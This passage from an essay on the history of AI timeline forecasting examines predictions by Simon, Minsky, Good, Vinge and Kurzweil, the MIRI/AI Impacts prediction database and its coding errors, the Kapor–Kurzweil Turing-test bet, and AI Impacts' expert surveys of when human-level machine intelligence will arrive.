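Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant. In the surrounding passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it isn't clear to Muehlhauser that Simon was talking about anything like HLMI. The passage does show that Simon wasn't forecasting the end of human employment. But people can keep jobs even if machines outperform them at everything, as long as the machines are worth more elsewhere. Simon's separate claim about technology covered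 "any work", and it failed whichever deadline we choose.

Minsky's forecasts got firmer with time. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but the forecast can't be refuted because he said only "may". In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is between 20 and 35 years, the deadline falls between 1987 and 2002. In 2002 computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably say what was in a photograph, so on any natural reading he was wrong, though "few compartments" is vague enough that a determined defender could dispute this. Minsky himself was unimpressed by progress in 1984, when *Fortune* reported his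 view that the expert systems of the day rested largely on twenty-year-old techniques.

The most extravagant early forecast appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach. He quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person, and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. No such machine existed by the 1978 deadline.

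But Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI which report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal when he saw the article in print, though Muehlhauser hasn't found a copy. That was years before the deadline, so Minsky wasn't retreating from a failed forecast. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot which could barely manage straight corridors was fit to explore the moon alone for months. The quotation shouldn't be counted as Minsky's forecast unless better evidence turns up.

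Minsky later said that at the time he had really agreed with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this remark dates from 1981. In 1977, McCarthy gave the range as "five to 500 years", or 1982 to 2477, so only the arrival of AI before 1982 could have shown him to be wrong in his lifetime.

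### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser checked many early predictions in their original context to test the common belief that AI researchers have always promised too much. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in a narrow field. Near the height of that boom, researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn each other against overselling.

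Some of the optimism in the first period was real and specific. In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted an explosion in machine-led science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed without the predicted event. But Good stated his margins, so we can see that he moved his central date sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970.

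Others were more doubtful even then. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, but he gave no date. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

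Most early papers on AI did not predict how fast the field would advance. Muehlhauser points out that sceptical researchers may have had less reason than optimists to write down their views. He guesses that he might have believed the optimists at the time if he had read for under fifteen hours and talked mostly to them. With more than forty hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He is more hopeful than Armstrong and colleagues that a careful reader could have picked the right side, though he admits that he can't set aside his knowledge of what happened next.

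A poll from 1972 is the best evidence that the optimists weren't typical, at least by then. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. (Rounding takes the total to 101%.)

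In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) uses Michie's poll to argue that researchers did not just predict "twenty years" every year after Dartmouth. Sixty-three people answered the poll, while the main database of early forecasts has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so if those eleven disagreed with the poll, they would be the outliers. Grace also warns that the form seems to have had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have ticked 50.

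The poll looks less impressive as a forecast. Writing for MIRI, Muehlhauser said that the experts would have been correct if AI didn't arrive by 2023, since their most common answer was "more than 50 years". That answer was right if, as seems fair, no computer of 2022 counts as intelligent at the adult human level. But most respondents, about 58%, chose 50 years or less and were wrong. "More than 50 years" also covers everything from 51 years to several thousand, as Muehlhauser concedes, and nobody asked the respondents how confident they were.

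Michie also brought AI researchers together at Lake Como in June 1972 to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, describes how they raised risks, such as political megalomaniacs using intelligent machines, but put off any action until the technology had advanced, saying it was "too early". Like "soon", the phrase has no deadline, and they didn't specify how capable the technology would have to be before they should act. Powell thinks the claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by worries about funding.

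### Turning sentences into dates

The main database of old forecasts began at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Two researchers there, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found that 95 of these gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. To compare them, Stuart Armstrong went through the list and reduced each to a single year, which he called the median estimate. He used these rules:

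- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the entry was a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he took that date without adjusting it.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" required a judgment call, because they could mean either a range or an end date. A forecast of AI within thirty years has its midpoint at fifteen years if the phrase is read as a range, but gives thirty years if it is read as an end date.

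*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how AI Impacts later recoded the same statements. AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each statement instead of one median: the latest year in which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist, and the earliest in which it implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The table applies both methods to Simon's forecast and to four sentences adapted from AI Impacts' examples and treated as statements made in 2012.

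| Statement | Armstrong's rules, as a range | Armstrong's rules, as a date | AI Impacts' coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within twenty years" (1960) | 1970 | 1980 | More likely than not from 1980 |
| "In about 100 years" | Not a range | 2112 | Less likely until 2112, more likely after |
| "Within about 100 years" | 2062 | 2112 | More likely than not from 2112 |
| "Obviously before 3000 AD" | 2506 | 3000 | More likely than not from 3000 |
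| "Not by 2050" | No rule fits | No rule fits | Less likely than not until 2050 |

A person who says "in about 100 years" and one who says "within about 100 years" probably don't disagree by half a century, but Armstrong's rules could place them that far apart. AI Impacts' method avoids this problem, but if someone is sure AI will arrive before 3000 AD and expects it by 2060, the coded date doesn't show the earlier expectation.

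McCarthy's "five to 500 years" is an extreme case. He named no single year, but the midpoint rule turns his range into 2229. Someone who gives such a range is probably thinking in multiples, as Good was. The middle would then be 50 years, which is ten times five and a tenth of 500, and the date would be 2027, about two centuries earlier.

Coding can also remove detail. Armstrong and Sotala mention that in 1950 Turing expected a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000, but on the next page they give his prediction as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".

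The original database counted the results of a large survey as a single prediction. It accidentally included Michie's poll of 67 scientists twice, because another paper had reported the same data. Darrach alone also had an entry, presumably for his article in *Life*. AI Impacts removed surveys, duplicates and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, added a few predictions that the collectors had missed, and ended up with 65. The middle estimate stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's coding. Under AI Impacts' own coding it became 2033 or 2037, depending on which of the two years one uses.

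### The cluster around twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result is that forecasters tend to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. In their counts, which use 16 to 25 years, 34 of the 95 predictions fall in that band. They tested it because of a popular theory that such a date lets a forecaster work on something important without being proved wrong during her career. They called the result "weak evidence", which seems right, because just over a third of the predictions is a lot for a ten-year band, but almost two thirds lie outside it. The coding also helps to fill the band, since it places both "within twenty years", treated as an end date, and "within forty years", treated as a range, inside it.

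They found that predictions often differed by fifty years and that seven fell beyond 2100. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI.

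They claimed that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI about twenty years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions, and graphs of the two groups' predictions had much the same shape. They took this as a strong hint that experts and laypeople were guessing in the same way.

### The spreadsheet error

In 2016 Katja Grace reported for AI Impacts that this comparison rested on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column that divided people into experts and non-experts. It had a column for the method behind each prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, which left 33. Sotala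 agreed that they had probably misread the column.

So they had compared experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who deferred to experts with everybody else. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. They had put the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the non-experts and Darrach among the experts. Grace thought only about ten entries were obviously in the wrong group, but advised against drawing any conclusion about experts from the result.

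Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, and the groups no longer looked alike.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse". In AI Impacts' version, only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers made predictions from 2000 onwards, and the AGI researchers' median was 18 years earlier than the others'. This gap doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to go into AGI research. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* says this kind of selection probably makes experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades.

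The withdrawn claim still appears in the abstract of a copy of the 2012 paper on Open Philanthropy's website. Armstrong and colleagues also repeated it in a 2014 paper, before anyone had spotted the error.

### What the database can still support

The findings that predictions disagree widely and that the Maes-Garreau law fails don't depend on the misread column, so they still hold. The finding that predictions cluster around twenty years holds in a weaker form. The cluster appears when all the predictions are pooled, and Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

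Armstrong and Sotala also inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the old mistakes, because 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same spread as all the others. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 forecasters split evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year groups have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. The failures include a larger share of short forecasts than the whole collection does, even though forecasters' habits never changed. If the failures had the same spread as the whole collection, habits must have changed.

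AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, though most of them came from the same twenty years. In its version of the database, the six predictions from before 1980 all gave a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time, so the earliest public forecasters were probably unusually optimistic.

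These forecasts don't show that experts have spent sixty years predicting human-level AI within twenty years. Muehlhauser notes that the collectors found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The sample may also reflect whom the collectors knew, since by Muehlhauser's count 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (He gives the remainder as 29, but 65 minus 46 is 19.)

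People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from people who only answer when asked. AI Impacts compared the database with surveys of similar groups and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, as one would expect if people with exciting views volunteer them more often.

### Why old forecasts rarely yield a score

In a 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked beyond AI for a large collection of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that could show how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He did not find one he could learn much from, even after commissioning a new study.

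Vague wording was one of the main obstacles to scoring the forecasts. A forecast from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so we can measure the error. A forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as "many", and whether a machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else would count as "high-IQ".

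Even a precisely worded prediction can be hard to score. One prediction from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15.

The old forecasts also seldom come with a probability, and we usually can't tell how difficult they were to get right. Someone can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion, so a judge needs to compare forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the previous trend. The chess forecasts of 1989 are a rare case in AI where this is possible. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because even for the most prominent studies Muehlhauser saw, nobody involved seems to have gone back to check the forecasts.

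Tetlock's earlier research on political experts avoids most of these faults and includes some forecasts made 25 years ahead. But when he published the results in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had declined towards chance at five years out, but by less than he had assumed, though people often cite the work as showing that experts do no better than chance at that range. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023, and the last forecasts come due in 2026.

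## Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates for the singularity

Vernor Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence either failed in 2023 or remains open until the end of 2030, depending on which sentence of his 1993 essay one uses. In the abstract, he predicted it "within thirty years", with the human era ending shortly after. He gave calendar years instead in the body of the essay, to avoid "relative-time ambiguity": "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

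The correction changed the forecast, because thirty years from 1993 is 2023. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, goes by the abstract and lists the prediction as closed and incorrect. That seems unfair to him, since he had corrected the phrase himself. (He wasn't careful throughout. Elsewhere in the essay he wished he could regard these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which would put them in 2013.)

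### "Surprised" before 2005 or after 2030

Nobody created superhuman intelligence before 2005, so Vinge was right about the early end of his range. He will be wrong about the late end if nobody has created it by the end of 2030. How wrong depends on what he meant by "surprised", a verbal probability like the ones Kent collected. If it means a 10% chance at each end, he gave a 90% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and his Brier score will be 0.81 if nothing happens by then. If it means 25%, he gave 75%, and the score will be 0.56.

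On the first reading, if the event has not happened by the end of 2026, someone who shared Vinge's view in 1993 should have lowered their probability of arrival by the end of 2030 from 90% to about 55%. This assumes that the middle 80% is spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, which leaves about 12 of the original percentage points for 2027 to 2030 and 10 for later.

The event itself is harder to define. Vinge listed four ways it could happen: a computer could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network could wake up together with its users, people could become so closely linked to computers that we might reasonably consider them superhumanly intelligent, or biologists could improve the human intellect. There is no agreed test for whether a computer is awake. The link between people and computers is an even looser criterion. Vinge thought that a person with a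 PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, so on a generous reading the event had happened before he predicted it.

Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Readers could check this decades before his deadline, and hardware kept improving. But he thought that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop that he cites put hardware as powerful as the brain ten to forty years away. The far end of that range is 2032, after his deadline.

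### What Kurzweil expects in 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil's dates for the singularity are further away than his titles suggest. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put it in 2045, forty years later. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the date at "around 2045". Kurzweil conceded in the sequel that forty years had been two full generations, and wrote that the event was now near in a different, more personal sense, since babies born in 2024 would be just finishing college when it happened. The first title could have meant five years or fifty. The second is even harder to prove wrong, because any event still to come was nearer in 2024 than in 2005.

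The sequel also gives a deadline that depends on when the book is read. Kurzweil tells readers that they are probably closer in time to the first superhuman AI than to the release of his 2012 book. For someone reading in 2024, that means superhuman AI will probably arrive by 2036, but for someone reading in 2034, the deadline is 2056.

Kurzweil has been consistent about the year 2029 but less consistent about what will happen then. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. In a 2024 interview on the radio programme Science Friday, he recalled predicting "the Turing test and also AGI", and by AGI he meant a computer that can do basically anything a human can. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes him making the broader claim.

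Kurzweil argues that passing the Turing test is nearly the same as reaching human-level AI. A program that instantly solved any maths problem would reveal that it was a machine, so a program that passes must hide some of its abilities, and by then it will far exceed the best humans in most fields. His argument may hold if experts question the program for hours, but a program could get through a short chat without being able to do most jobs.

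Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 people will merge with AI, extending their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that this will multiply our intelligence "a billion fold", while his 2024 book has "many millions-fold". Nobody can check either figure without a unit of intelligence. A reviewer for Nautilus noticed that the date had also become vaguer, from "by 2045" to some time in the 2040s, although the introduction to the 2024 book still gives 2045.

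### From the price of computing to a date

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: information technologies get exponentially cheaper, because engineers use each generation to design the next. AI Impacts (2015), in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed how he got from there to 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
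2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers will perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

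Kurzweil did not count the early 2030s as the singularity, because he thought that matching the capacity of all human brains would not expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why the singularity should come at a billion times that capacity, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive.

The last step also needs computing to get cheaper much faster than it has so far. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between 2032 and 2045 takes about thirty doublings, or one every five months. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which works out to the same rate. At that rate, thirty doublings take forty years, which would put the singularity at about 2072.

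Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time will shrink, as it does in the "doubly exponential" growth he described in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). But on Science Friday he described the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means a constant doubling time. *The Singularity is Nearer* still says that "we have kept on schedule". The blog essay *Halfway to the Singularity* disputes this, arguing that computing power per dollar is falling short of the 2005 projection.

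Kurzweil acknowledged that AI would need software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and researchers quickly turned the data into working models. AI Impacts objected that he never converted this progress into a number of years, so it gives no reason to expect the software in time for the hardware. Developers have since built language models by training them on huge amounts of text, without detailed brain scans. If his 2029 date proves correct, cheap computing will have mattered as he expected, but the software will have come from a different source.

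### How people graded his predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil also described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for people to grade his predictions. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct. By October he had found 147 in the same book, and he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, for a score of 86%. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if what it described was only a few years away, which he thought close enough because he had made his predictions by decade.

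Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier coded the 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked outside volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people made 531 assessments. They worked through the statements in random order and gave the predictions until 2011 to come true. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) also reports results from volunteers on the website Youtopia, who were harsher, although nobody randomised which statements they saw. Armstrong later split the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the share of each rating.

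| Year predicted | Raters | Statements | True or mostly true | In between | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% (partially correct) | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% (cannot decide) | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% (cannot decide) | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% (cannot decide) | 67% |

Of the nine volunteers' assessments, 27% were plain "true" and 32% were plain "false". For 2019, the shares of assessments were 12% and 52%. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

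Much of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers probably comes from wording. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players as pins, and because he considered any device with a processor that serves one person to be a personal computer. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined several such defences in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil said in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear", which can be called correct if it means that phones and tablets would take over many of their functions. But many such devices were already on sale in 2005, so on this reading the prediction was already true when he made it.

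Kurzweil had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. When challenged on this in early 2010, he replied that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie answered that three-dimensional chips were a niche product. By October, Kurzweil was claiming only that most chips made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were three-dimensional, and he conceded that the technology was not yet common in all chips. He still denied that the prediction was false. His prediction about displays that project images onto the eye required only a few examples, because he had never said that they would be common.

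The way Armstrong divided the text into statements also affected Kurzweil's score. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer, commenting under *Assessing Kurzweil*, said he had marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that most local roads would stay the same. Splitting could also lower his score. Another commenter pointed out that if three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is false, the raters count four errors where Kurzweil might count one.

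Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false on any reading. He predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays in front of the eyes, and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. Every rater who assessed these claims marked them false. For a few other predictions, the verdict depended on the date of assessment. Kurzweil expected most meetings to take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but looked true a few months later because of the pandemic.

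The volunteers' scores are hard to interpret because nobody graded other people's predictions from 1999 in the same way. Rennie argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that ordinary people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but the French already had almost three million terminals for this in 1987. Armstrong was kinder, saying he thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions like these, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

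A commenter who looked through Kurzweil's 2019 predictions thought he had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, than on hardware and biology. If that pattern holds, his prediction for 2029 is more likely to come true than the one for 2045, which requires nanotechnology that works inside the brain.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil agreed with a sceptic, the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, on how to judge at least his 2029 forecast. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would have passed the Turing test by that year. Kapor bet that none would. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity.

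Alan Turing left out many details of the test, including how long the interviews should last and how expert the judges should be. The two men supplied most of these details in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Each man, or his representative, sits on a committee with a third member they choose together. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants who are strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three humans by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

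To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the humans. Without the ranking, lenient judges who called everyone human could pass a computer that they all found the least convincing of the four. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, so "by 2029" includes 2029.

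The rules still don't specify how many trials the computer must pass, and this could decide the bet. A session consists of at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes. If a computer has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, and the judges decide independently, it has a 22% chance of fooling at least two of the three judges in a given trial. Over three trials, its chance of meeting this condition is 52% if one success is enough, but 1% if it must succeed in all three. The committee can settle this in its detailed rules, preferably before anyone knows the votes.

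The bet was still open in 2026, with three years left. Kurzweil has not tried to claim an easy win. When people credited the chatbot Eugene Goostman with passing a Turing test in 2014, he found it lacking and posted a transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test.

Much stronger results have followed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system simultaneously, then say which was the human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. By June 2026, Rao (2026) had reported in *AI has passed the Turing test*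 that two models had passed.

These results don't meet the terms of the bet:

| | Kapor and Kurzweil's bet | Jones and Bergen's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once |
| Human competitors | Three | One |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Recruited participants |
| To pass | Convince two judges and rank as high as two of the humans | Be chosen at least about as often as the human |

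The difference in length probably matters most, because in two hours a judge can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions and set unfamiliar problems. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70%, which supporters of the shorter test sometimes cite, were part of his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not his criterion for passing. It also notes that results depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. With its best instructions, GPT-4, an earlier model, passed as human in only 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

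In October 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus nevertheless gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A win would settle the claim he made in 1999, but it would not show that a computer can do anything a human can, which is what he now says he predicted for 2029.

### How the 2029 date looks now

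Kurzweil published his date, 2029, thirty years ahead and has kept to it. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' aggregate forecast for human-level machine intelligence was around 2060. When he began drafting his 2024 book, Metaculus forecasters put general AI in the 2040s or 2050s. By May 2022 their forecast had moved to 2029, and for a while it was as early as 2026. In October 2025 their median date for a long, adversarial Turing test was May 2029. These forecasters had seen modern language models, which did not exist when Kurzweil chose his date.

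He also complains, fairly, about sceptics who change their standards after the fact. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would be among the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do, and estimated that it was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. Poggio then questioned whether this was real intelligence. Such responses make other people's predictions harder to fulfil, which is the opposite of what Kurzweil did for his own by reading "common" loosely.

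The forecasts agree with each other, but nobody yet knows whether they are right. Kurzweil's forecast was also less unusual than his admirers suggest. The New Republic's *The Prophet* credits him with creating the schedule for AI, but I. J. Good and Vinge had published dates before him. Kurzweil recalls that at a Stanford conference held to discuss his prediction, the average estimate was a hundred years and nobody else shared his estimate of thirty. That may be true of the people at the conference, but among the people whose predictions Armstrong coded, the median estimate was 2030.

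## Surveys that ask experts for a date

Vinge and Kurzweil each gave their own dates, but since 2016 AI Impacts has collected forecasts from hundreds, and later thousands, of AI researchers, using almost the same questions each time. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Michie's respondents in 1972 ticked a range of years, but Grace asks for probabilities, so each respondent's answers give part of a curve of probability over time.

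### How the answers become one date

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI in two formats and assigned respondents to them at random. One half named years: how long until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%? The other half named probabilities: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (Most other questions said 50 years. The 40 was a slip in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it for consistency.)

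Each respondent therefore gave three points, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to them. They used the gamma distribution, in which the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*ᵏ⁻¹*e*⁻ˣ d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/θ

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and the constant Γ(*k*) makes it level off at 100%. For someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 give a close fit, with the curve reaching those probabilities after 5, 20 and 53 years. A curve of this kind usually can't pass through all three points because it has only two numbers to adjust.

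Finally, the researchers average everybody's curves, year by year, and report when the average reaches 50%. A small change of opinion can move that date a long way. Suppose some respondents are sure that HLMI will arrive in the 2030s and the rest are sure that it will arrive in the 2070s. If 51% of them expect the 2030s, the reported date is 2039, but if only 49% do, the average stays at 49% for thirty years and the reported date is 2070. Real answers are more spread out, but the date is still this sensitive wherever the averaged curve is nearly flat.

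The method also works poorly for people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the researchers had to enter an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

### Four surveys in eight years

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
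| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For the first survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, the researchers contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences. From 2023 they invited authors from six venues. (Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. Small changes to the code later moved it by a year.)

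AI Impacts published its newest survey results only in September 2026. All the respondents had answered before anyone had seen the AI models of 2025 and 2026, so even the newest forecast date does not take those models into account. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the previous one had far more respondents. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

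The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. This should have moved their median slightly later, to the date by which they had originally given HLMI a 55% chance of arriving. Instead, later respondents gave dates up to 19 years earlier. They must have been reacting to progress in AI, unless the change reflects a different mix of respondents. Only 45 of the people in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016.

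The forecast date for HLMI moved most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. Grace and colleagues had also widened their pool of respondents, but people from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain the change. Dates for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of these tasks had been forecast for only a few years away, so their dates had less room to move.

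### Two formats, seventeen years apart

In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, while those who named probabilities for fixed years gave it an even chance by 2057. This 17-year difference due to question format is larger than the change in the forecast date after a year of ChatGPT.

Asking for probabilities instead of years also produced later dates in the previous surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the two groups' answers.

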